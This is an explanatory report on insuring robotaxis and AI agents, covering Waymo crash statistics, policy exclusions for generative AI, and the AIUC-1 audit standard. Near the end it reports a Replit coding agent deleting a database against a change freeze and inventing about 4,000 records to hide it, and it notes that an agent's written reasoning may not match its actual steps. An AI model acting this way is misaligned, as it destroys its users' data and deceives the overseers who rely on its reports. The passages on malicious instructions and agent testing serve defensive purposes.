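People make a liability claim when they think someone else owes them money for a crash. Claims therefore reflect fault, unlike crash counts. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, often at a stop sign or red light. A crash count includes all 48, but few should lead Waymo to pay a claim.

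Claims can also capture harm that crash counts miss. In October 2025, a Waymo car drove onto a freeway it was not equipped to use and stopped in the right lane, just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers exclude this crash because they count only crashes involving contact with its vehicle, and nothing touched the car. The people in the truck could still make a claim against the company.

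Claims can fall by more than accidents do. A Waymo's cameras record every crash, so the company can defeat a weak claim that an ordinary driver's insurer might have paid to avoid a dispute. A company can also settle small claims itself, without going through its insurer. An injured person in California usually has two years to sue, so the most recent miles may look safer than they were because some claims have not been filed yet.

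Waymo employees also helped write both studies. Swiss Re's participation gives some protection against bias, but its data on claims involving human drivers are private, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the work. They can repeat studies that use the crash reports American companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator.

### Crash reports through 2026

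Waymo calculates the following rates from those reports, for 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. The human figures depend partly on an estimate that people fail to report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent.

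Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared the crash rates of automated and human drivers for IIHS. They read 736 crash reports from several companies and judged that a reasonable person, ignoring the costly sensors and the company's name on the car, might have called the police in only 22 percent of cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles through 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

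Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, though Waymo had only two crashes there. Its cars were in crashes with cyclists slightly more often than human drivers' cars, but three crashes are too few to support much of a conclusion. Waymo's newer and larger record has 9 crashes with injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate.

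The choice of human baseline can matter more than the number of miles. For San Francisco, Waymo gives human drivers 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give them 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, and adds an estimate of unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury crashes than the human baseline by Waymo's method, and 76 percent fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method. An insurer setting a price would expect more than twice as many of these crashes if it cut the human rate by 76 percent rather than 90.

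About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell about as much as crashes with injuries. Empty cars therefore probably explain only part of the improvement. Teoh and colleagues also caution that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily safe.

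### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was lower.

Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a death. At the human rate, R is 1 − 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower, we need a distance at which a car no better than the human average would have only a 5 percent chance of such a clean record. Setting Rⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

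n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That distance is about 3 divided by the human death rate per mile, because ln(0.05) is about −3. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. Bodily injury claims are more frequent, at 1.11 per million miles, so the same calculation gives only 2.7 million miles. Claims can therefore provide evidence after about a hundredth of the distance.

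Waymo has driven nearly 275 million miles, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. Humanoid Liability, a website for lawyers, dates the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. That September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Counting both deaths, regardless of fault, raises the required distance to about 578 million miles.

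The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If they had been in only two, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 6 percent chance of being in so few. This is encouraging, but Waymo considers its mileage too low for a firm conclusion about deaths.

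Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would need 44 years to cover that distance.

### When the driver changes overnight

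These calculations assume that the crash rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its figures combine every version that has carried passengers or driven empty on public roads. The company argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for reliable statistics, and that it tests each new version separately before release. Both points are reasonable, but if a recent update made crashes more frequent, the combined figures might not show it.

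Waymo's cars now drive about 17 million miles a month. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 17 bodily injury claims but only 0.4 fatal crashes. If an update ran on the whole fleet and made ordinary injuries as common as they are with human drivers, an insurer could therefore notice fairly soon, allowing for late claims. It would have to judge the risk of deaths largely from older versions and simulations.

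New places raise a similar problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) considers how to price cover when a fleet's operating conditions change. "Credibility" is the weight Z in the formula for nuclear property insurance. Waymo's record so far comes from cities with little snow. If an insurer in a snowy city gave equal weight to Waymo's claims record and the human rate, it would expect about 0.55 injury claims per million miles, seven times Waymo's rate in the 25.3-million-mile study.

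### Faults that spread across a fleet

Robotaxis that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make theirs mostly independently. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars in Austin repeatedly broke the rules for stopped school buses. In April 2026 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a Chinese company, stopped all over Wuhan at about the same time, some on freeways. Several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI.

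Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times as many as in October 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). If a bad update caused one crash for every 100 cars before engineers withdrew it, a fleet of 4,000 would have 40 crashes and one of 20,000 would have 200. Insurers could pay for 200 ordinary crashes, which would cost far less than a major hurricane. Shared software also makes the mistake faster to fix, since engineers can correct it in every car without retraining 20,000 drivers.

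An insurer can price these risks only if the company reports its failures honestly. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main competitor at the time. The robotaxi braked, but she ended up underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to federal regulators left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of that year.

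The omission mattered for liability as well as safety, because leaving out the dragging made the human driver seem responsible for almost all of the woman's injuries. The company that might owe damages also controlled the best record of what had happened.

Companies still differ widely in how much they disclose. Waymo publishes its mileage, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies released little or no mileage data. Tesla removes most of the important details, including the account of what happened, from the public versions of its crash reports.

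### Who pays when no one is driving

American states have no single rule for crashes caused by driverless cars. An injured person can usually sue the company that operates the car for negligence, or the car's makers for a defect. With a Waymo, both claims are mostly against the same company, since Waymo develops the driving software and operates the fleet. Liability is harder to assign when the car is privately owned, because the owner may have had no control over the software.

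Under a 2018 British act, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, but the insurer has a financial reason to find out whether it was. The insurer can also limit what it owes a policyholder who knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

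The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 builds on this system. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorized car drives, and prosecutors cannot charge the person in the driver's seat for how it drives itself. Authorized cars must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than the average that Waymo uses. The act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold safety information. Cruise's conduct shows why an insurer would want such a rule.

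*Waymo partners with Allianz on insurance ahead of European robotaxi rollout* (Browning, 2026) describes an agreement between Waymo and Allianz Partners that covers fleet and product liability insurance, claims handling and safety research. Such an arrangement could give an insurer more safety data than a questionnaire would. But Waymo raised $5 billion in October 2026 and could pay many ordinary claims itself, so the threat of a higher premium would have limited force.

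Insurers have so far done more to measure the safety of robotaxis than to improve it. None of the studies of claims or crashes tests whether insurers made Waymo's cars safer, and the company had other reasons to be careful, especially after Cruise lost its permits over one crash and its aftermath.

### Automated driving and the seven conditions

| Condition | Robotaxis in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frequent observable losses | Yes for damage and injuries; too few deaths to measure |
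| Inspectable hazards | Partly; insurers can study crashes more easily than software |
| Codified safe practice | Partly; traffic law applies, but companies largely write their own safety tests |
| Bounded and largely uncorrelated damage | Bounded for each car, but shared software links the fleet |
| Clear causation | Usually, if the company shares its recordings |
| Mostly accidental loss | Yes |
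| Insurer leverage | Limited over a large company, even where cover is compulsory |

Business software and consumer chatbots share the features that make robotaxis harder to insure than ordinary cars: developers change them often, one fault can affect many users, and the company usually holds the records. They mostly lack the conditions that made the claims studies possible, since AI legal assistants and customer-service chatbots have no agreed equivalent of the mile for comparing performance, and nobody has to report their mistakes to a regulator. Insurers would need to find a suitable unit before they could work out how many claims they need to price such products.

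Insurers could compare some AI products with a human baseline too. For example, they already have malpractice claims against doctors and could compare them with claims over software that makes the same diagnoses. They would have to match the patients in the two groups as carefully as Swiss Re matched the roads in its driving comparison.

The worst possible harms from frontier models resemble deaths in the RAND calculation, but they may be far rarer, and there is no human baseline for comparison. Frequent small claims are also less informative about severe harms from models than from cars. A car that avoids minor collisions is likely to avoid many fatal ones, because avoiding either depends on seeing the road and braking in time, but a model could rarely give customers the wrong refund policy and still help someone attack a power grid.

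## What insurers can learn from AI losses so far

Insurers can compare robotaxis with human drivers by counting crashes and miles driven for both. They have much less data on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or code. Businesses now use it to write advertisements, estimate building costs and answer customers. When that work goes wrong, someone may claim on an ordinary business policy that the insurer priced without considering AI.

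### Silent cover and the new exclusions

A typical American business carries commercial general liability insurance. It pays when other people claim for bodily injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury," which includes libel and some copyright infringement. If a shop's chatbot libels a customer, an older policy may cover the claim because nothing in it excludes AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this silent cover to insurers' discovery twenty years ago that ordinary policies covered hacking, a risk they had never priced.

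Many businesses count on silent cover. The Geneva Association (2025), a research body for the insurance industry, surveyed 600 business customers in six countries. More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large firms believed their existing policies covered generative AI.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes the standard wording that most American general liability insurers use as the basis for their policies. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI, which insurers could attach to policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and another applies only to harm from products and finished work.

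The phrase "arising out of" can make an AI exclusion broad. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a wider exclusion, which removes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. Berkley intended it for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of employee benefits, rather than for general liability. An insurer's duty to pay for a legal defense usually depends on the allegations in the complaint, so the word "alleged" means a business could lose coverage for its defense because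 someone wrongly accused it of using AI.

In Trout's model, a business with an exclusion takes as much care as it would without insurance, because it again bears the loss. But the insurer then has little reason to find out which uses of AI are dangerous, and a careful user gets the same exclusion as a reckless one. Exclusions may also make AI losses harder to see. A business that wants its insurer to pay has a reason not to record AI's part in an accident, and a victim who hopes to collect from the insurer has a reason not to mention AI in the complaint.

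### Filing an exclusion and using it

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. According to Rosanes, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage found 4,078 state filing records up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force.

Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) describes those records as policies in its headline, but a filing in force only means that the insurer may use the wording. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents, explains that insurers often file wording to have the option of using it, then decide customer by customer whether to apply it. AIG, for example, has filed an exclusion but says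 it has no current plans to use it.

The number of records also overstates how many insurers are involved. If each record is one form filed by one company in one state, a group that files three forms for four subsidiaries in 50 states produces 600 records. Four such groups would account for all the records in force. An analysis of filings from early 2026, described by the Big "I", found that seven insurers had made over 60 percent of the filings.

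Regulators have rarely objected. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that they had approved more than 80 percent of large insurers' requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland, citing the technology news site The Information. The analysis of early 2026 filings found that only about 41 percent had been approved, but less than 1 percent had been refused. The two figures may not conflict, because most of the remaining filings were probably still pending or in states that let insurers use wording without formal approval.

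Some insurers do use these exclusions. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes one from an actual policy, which excludes any claim "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. But nobody seems to have published a count of policies that contain one. In July 2026, Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO wording, did not know how many insurers were adopting it (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). That September, *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) described a market with no clear standard.

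Customers and brokers may resist broad exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### Lawsuits, news reports and paid claims

The most quoted figure on AI losses is a 978 percent rise in American lawsuits involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025. CSIS traces it to data from Testudo, a company that sells AI insurance, through the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The figure may come from a March 2026 white paper by the two companies and MIT, which P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence describes.

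An increase of 978 percent means almost 11 times as many lawsuits, but the starting number must have been small, because ChatGPT did not appear until late 2022. CSIS also describes the figure as growth in the cumulative total, which can only go up. That total grew by 137 percent in the last year, so about 58 percent of all the lawsuits would date from 2025. Lawsuits have clearly become more common, but the percentage can't be used to work out how many there were or what they cost.

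A general liability policy would not cover many of them either. Patent claims made up 11.9 percent of the cases and copyright claims 11.2 percent, according to Insurance Journal. Another 10.2 percent were "personal injury" claims, but these concerned privacy and the misuse of personal data rather than physical harm.

CSIS cites two other counts. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, estimates that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140 percent, which implies about 330 the year before. Stanford University's AI Index lists 362 AI incidents for 2025, up 55 percent. It has drawn its incident counts from a public database that relies mainly on news reports.

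| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Accusations that reach a court | Small losses, private settlements, and harm whose victims don't know AI was involved |
| News reports | Events that journalists notice | Routine mistakes and losses that businesses keep quiet |
| Paid claims | Losses that a policy covers | Uninsured and excluded losses, and those below the deductible |

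If a shop's AI assistant quotes the wrong price to 5,000 people and the shop loses $40 on each sale, it loses $200,000. There may be no lawsuit or news story, and the shop's insurance policy may not cover the loss. A faked video of a politician could make news around the world without costing insurers anything. A failed lawsuit can cost an insurer a lot in legal fees even if the AI did nothing wrong.

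Paid claims are the most useful of these measures for setting a price, but insurers may already have paid for AI losses without labeling them that way. If an accountant's AI software invents a figure, the insurer may record the loss as a professional mistake. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London market, the organizers warned that the answers mostly reflected opinions rather than data, because insurers collected little information on how customers used AI. An insurer that excludes AI from its policies will also stop receiving many of the claims it could learn from.

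### The Geneva Association's assessment

The Geneva Association tested generative AI against Berliner's nine criteria for what insurers can cover:

| Criterion | Assessment of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Random losses | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Largest possible loss | Fails, because one fault could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Fails, because false information and fines could be very costly |
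| Loss frequency | Hard to estimate now, but likely to be sufficient in the medium term |
| Hidden information | Fails, because insurers struggle to verify risks and safeguards |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty raises prices, especially for small businesses |
| Acceptable limits | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
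| Law | Rules on copyright and liability are still changing |

CSIS lists the same three failures in one passage but replaces average loss with loss frequency in another. The Geneva Association's own summary confirms the list in the table.

The association calls the ratings subjective, and the one for average loss seems the weakest. It is based on how costly some incidents could be, which concerns the largest loss rather than the average. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay only 812 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer. CSIS compares that case with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement to show how widely AI losses vary. But the settlement was over how a developer obtained its training material, and few businesses that use chatbots face that kind of claim. An insurer that covered only businesses that use chatbots might find its average loss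 moderate.

Hidden information is the more serious problem for safety, because insurers cannot reward safeguards they cannot observe. The survey also found that demand for cover was strongest among firms that used generative AI heavily or had already suffered severe failures, which is consistent with adverse selection.

### How many claims an insurer needs

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate how often its customers make AI claims, and the claims have nothing to do with one another. If it expects n claims, the standard deviation of the actual number is about √n. There is a 90 percent chance that the number will be within 1.645 × √n of the average. For that margin to be 5 percent of n,

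1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n, so n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

Actuaries have long used 1,082 claims as a standard for how many an insurer needs before it can rely on its claims record alone. If one policy in 1,000 has an AI claim each year, an insurer with 50,000 policies would get 50 claims a year and take almost 22 years to reach that standard. Even that rate may be too high. The United States has roughly 6 million businesses with employees, so 800 consumer lawsuits in a year is about one for every 7,500 businesses.

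Developers replace their main models within months. In six months, the insurer with 50,000 policies would expect 25 claims, so it could estimate the claim frequency only to within about 33 percent. By then, many customers might have switched to a different model.

The total cost of claims is even harder to estimate. To estimate it with the same accuracy, an insurer needs 1,082 × (1 + c²) claims, where c is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If a few claims are enormous, c could easily be 3, and the insurer would need 10,820 claims.

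The problem is smaller than these numbers suggest, because few insurers need an estimate within 5 percent before they start selling a policy. They can charge extra for the uncertainty and correct the price later. The insurer in the example would need only about 43 claims for an estimate within 25 percent, and it would have them in less than a year.

Insurers would also need far fewer than 1,082 claims to learn whether an important safeguard works. Suppose that having an employee check the AI's work halves the frequency of claims, from one in 1,000 policies a year to one in 2,000. If half the customers had such checks, an insurer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, after about 94,000 policy-years and 70 claims. With 50,000 policies, that would take about two years.

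Many customers would change models in those two years, but human checks might remain useful with each new one. An insurer could therefore learn which habits prevent losses without having time to learn the exact risk of any one model. As with cyber insurance, the two groups of customers would have to be otherwise similar.

### Judgment, testing and incident reports

Businesses seem to have many small AI failures. In the Geneva Association's survey, 34.7 percent of respondents had experienced or heard of generative AI giving inaccurate or misleading information at their company. Most of those failures probably cost too little to justify a claim. Insurers could still learn from them if customers kept records and shared them, as boiler inspectors learned from defects that had not yet caused an explosion.

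Insurers can also price by judgment, as they did with nuclear power. The Geneva Association urges them to model scenarios and sell trial products rather than wait for perfect data. This is reasonable advice for an insurer that keeps its coverage limits low, since a wrong guess won't ruin it. The advice helps less with safety, because an insurer can give a discount for a safeguard without evidence that it works. If the safeguard is useless, customers will pay for it and be no safer.

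For some kinds of AI, insurers can use tests instead of past claims to set prices. The reinsurer Munich Re sells cover for AI that performs worse than promised. Its experts examine the model, and the premium depends on the model's error rate. The policy can pay for a customer's financial loss even if no one has sued. For example, Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool and insures its performance.

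If such a tool makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases, an insurer needs about 53,000 test cases to estimate that rate as precisely as in the claims example. Software can work through them quickly, and the insurer can run the same tests on the next version. But someone must already know the right answers, and the test cases must resemble real ones. These requirements are much easier to meet for a mortgage tool than for a chatbot that people can ask anything. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine writes in the Geneva Association report that general-purpose models can answer such a wide range of questions that it is extremely difficult to anticipate every possible incident.

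New laws will produce some data on more serious events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. Both laws concern severe dangers, such as a developer losing control of a model, so they don't require a company to report that its chatbot misquoted a price. The reports may help insurers of frontier developers if the states share enough detail, but will do little for insurers of ordinary businesses.

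CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would be modeled on an aviation program that lets pilots and others report safety problems confidentially. Such a database could show how AI fails and which failures recur. Working out how often those failures happen would also require data on how much businesses use AI, since a model could draw many reports because it is dangerous or just because it is widely used.

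### Whether small losses predict large ones

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $50,000 AI claim in a year. It expects 100 claims and $5 million in losses, and in most years it will get between 80 and 120 claims. Now suppose half of the customers use the same model, and a faulty update leads 2 percent of those 50,000 to file a claim. The insurer must pay 1,000 extra claims, which come to another $50 million. Its records from ordinary years would not have shown how likely this was.

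To prepare for such an update, the insurer needs to know which model each customer uses, much as fire insurers needed maps of where their customers' buildings stood.

Lessons from small losses can help insurers prevent large ones with the same cause. Lyons describes a factory where a badly adjusted AI camera passes a run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. If insurers had already responded to claims over single faulty items by requiring workers to check samples, those checks could stop the run. Insurers can learn almost nothing from small losses about dangers with other causes, such as a frontier model helping someone make a biological weapon.

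### What insurers sell now

Businesses can already buy cover for some AI losses. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, covers legal costs and damages when a model makes errors or performs worse than expected. Hartford Steam Boiler has offered small businesses a policy for AI losses since March 2026. CFC, a specialist insurer, wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its products in June. In December the cyber insurer Coalition announced additions that confirm and expand its AI cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026).

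Some of this cover is narrower than it sounds. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies, but mainly for companies that develop their own models, so a company that only uses ChatGPT may not be able to claim. The added cover includes losses from tampering with training data and from negligently failing to get permission to use material. According to CSIS, the highest limits on specialist AI policies are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

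A business that cannot insure against AI losses often cannot recover them from the developer either. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000 for most kinds of loss, even if a fault in the model cost it millions. The cap also limits what the company's insurer could recover from OpenAI, so developers may face little financial pressure to fix their models even if claims rise among businesses that use AI.

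A few insurers now attach conditions that could make deployers more careful. Before covering a business, underwriters at Beazley ask how it manages its AI. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they complied with the act's governance rules, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Customers' answers on insurance forms can be as unreliable for AI as they were for computer security. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company goes further by linking its cover to a certificate that requires outside testing of a customer's AI agents.

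## Inspecting an AI agent for insurance under the AIUC-1 standard

An AI agent takes a goal in ordinary language, plans how to reach it and acts, for example by placing orders or moving money. It can do damage before anyone has read its output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 to certify and insure such agents. According to Fortune (2025), it combines a technical standard called AIUC-1 with independent audits and liability cover priced by how safe the agent is.

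AIUC's case for inspecting agents begins with how little insurers know about them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was in silent cover as of March 2026. It also contrasts two surveys, in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this is weak evidence that the underwriters are wrong. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overstated and point out that AIUC gains if specialist AI cover grows.

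### What the standard requires

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 130 more specific controls beneath them. Half of the controls are mandatory and half optional, according to Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, and the list depends on what the agent can do. The full text of the July 2026 release accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Some examples:

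| Subject | Main controls | Optional controls |
|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | Restrict the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its calls | Have a person approve sensitive actions |
| Records | Log inputs, processing steps and outputs | Log the full chain of the agent's actions; make the logs hard to alter |
| Changes | Name someone to approve changes such as a new model | Verify software with digital signatures |
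| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Supply the model developer's test results | Watch for attempts at misuse |

Outside experts must test the agent at least every three months. They look for harmful answers, invented facts, answers outside the agent's job and unsafe use of tools, and they check how well it resists attack.

An insurer can learn only a limited amount about frontier models from a certificate, because the auditor relies on the model developer's own tests for the most severe dangers (last row of the table). AIUC-1 mainly covers businesses that build or use agents, and it has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models.

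### How ElevenLabs got its policy

ElevenLabs makes AI voice software, and businesses use more than three million of its voice agents to answer support calls, sell products and book appointments. On February 11, 2026, ElevenLabs (2026) announced that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1.

Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC accredited, describes the usual process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). The company first decides which agents to submit. AIUC reviews their safeguards and helps the company fix any gaps, then tests the agents in the live system. An auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC decides whether to issue the certificate. The process normally takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter and a full audit before renewal.

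ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Many were simulated attacks modeled on real AI failures. The policy can cover losses when an agent gives a customer incorrect information. The announcement omits the number of failed tests and the policy's price, limit and insurer. At its launch, AIUC advertised cover of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. A competitor, Armilla AI (2026), offers up to $25 million, and ElevenLabs may have bought less than either amount.

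According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, a company whose agent fails a test fixes the weakness before AIUC issues the certificate. For customers who already have cover, Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between. Customers who fix the problem would keep their terms, and the others would face a higher premium or lose the policy at renewal. A lapsed certificate could also give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim. These are proposals, and the standard itself sets no prices or penalties.

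A certificate for ElevenLabs also doesn't show whether a particular customer's agent is safe. One customer might connect a voice agent to a list of opening hours, and another to a payment system. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a supplier's certificate cannot show that a specific use is properly set up. ElevenLabs customers can seek their own certificates, and the company says its platform takes them up to 75 percent of the way.

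### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues want insurers to use test results where they lack claims. They give a simplified formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance of a failure each time the agent works, and exposure is how much work it does. The other three factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, its industry, and accumulation, which is the risk of correlated losses.

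Suppose an agent handles 5 million calls a year, 1 call in 100,000 leads to a claim, and a claim costs $2,000. The expected loss is $100,000. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for a risky industry and 1.2 for accumulation raises this to $144,000, and a 10 percent profit margin brings the premium to $160,000. If 1 call in 10,000 actually led to a claim, the premium should be $1.6 million.

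So the insurer needs a good estimate of a very small failure rate. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. RAND applied the same reasoning to deaths in automated cars. Even a perfect score on 5,835 tests would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,950. If those tests were spread evenly over 14 categories, the limit for any one category would be about 1 in 140. AIUC would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 100,000.

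Running that many tests can be affordable because a tester can copy the agent and run many conversations at once. Checking the answers may cost more than producing them, though another AI model can do some of the checking.

More importantly, attacks are not a random sample of ordinary calls. An agent might fail in 5 percent of simulated attacks and still almost never mislead a real customer, because few customers attack it. Trout and colleagues therefore use attacks mainly to estimate how bad a failure could be, and realistic everyday tasks to estimate how often failures happen. A count that mixes the two kinds of test doesn't help much in setting a price.

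### What an inspector can see

Inspectors cannot yet calculate safe limits for an AI model the way boiler inspectors calculated them from the thickness of a boiler's plates. Trout and colleagues consider investigating accidents with interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out from a model's internal activity why it gives a particular answer. They think this is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the methods are and developers would have to give outsiders extensive access to their models.

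Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which is far easier to inspect. But the written reasoning may not match the steps the model took, and AIUC advises financial institutions not to treat it as an authoritative record. It recommends instead recording what the agent did, including the tools it used, the permissions it had and any human approvals.

An agent's account of events can be false. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a working database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to hide the deletion. Logs that the agent cannot alter would expose such a deception, but AIUC-1 makes tamper-evident logs optional, which is a weakness.

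Inspectors can learn more from the software around the model. Suppose a customer-service agent can issue refunds of up to $50, and a separate program blocks refunds after the first 100 each day. The agent then cannot refund more than $5,000 a day, whatever the model does. An inspector can check both limits without knowing how the model works, much as a boiler inspector could check for a pressure gauge.

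Trout and colleagues mention a similar rule for agents that might read malicious instructions. An agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read material from untrusted sources, see private data, and send messages outside the company or make important changes. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and customer files should not also be able to send anything outside the company. This rule resembles those in boiler codes, since two inspectors applying it should usually reach the same answer.

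Restricting an agent's permissions does less to limit harm from what it tells people. A voice agent with no access to money or files can still give a caller dangerous medical advice. Insurers of such agents have to rely more on tests of the model's behavior.

### Whether tests predict behavior in use

A test conversation with an AI agent may differ from the one that later causes a loss, whereas a boiler's pressure test strained the metal much as normal use did. Trout and colleagues note that safeguards that hold at the start of a conversation can weaken as it goes on, so short tests could make an agent look safer than it is.

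Agents that would each pass a test alone can also fail when they interact. In one experiment that Trout and colleagues describe, two agents encountered the same scam and both correctly judged it fake. But they agreed with each other instead of checking, which left them too confident in the safety of the system they were overseeing. An insurer that tested each agent separately would have missed this overconfidence.

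Tests can still distinguish better systems from worse ones. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from models of similar ability and age, the results varied widely between developers, apparently because their safeguards differed. An insurer covering copyright claims could reasonably charge more for the models that did worse, but it would still need to find out whether those models also led to more claims.

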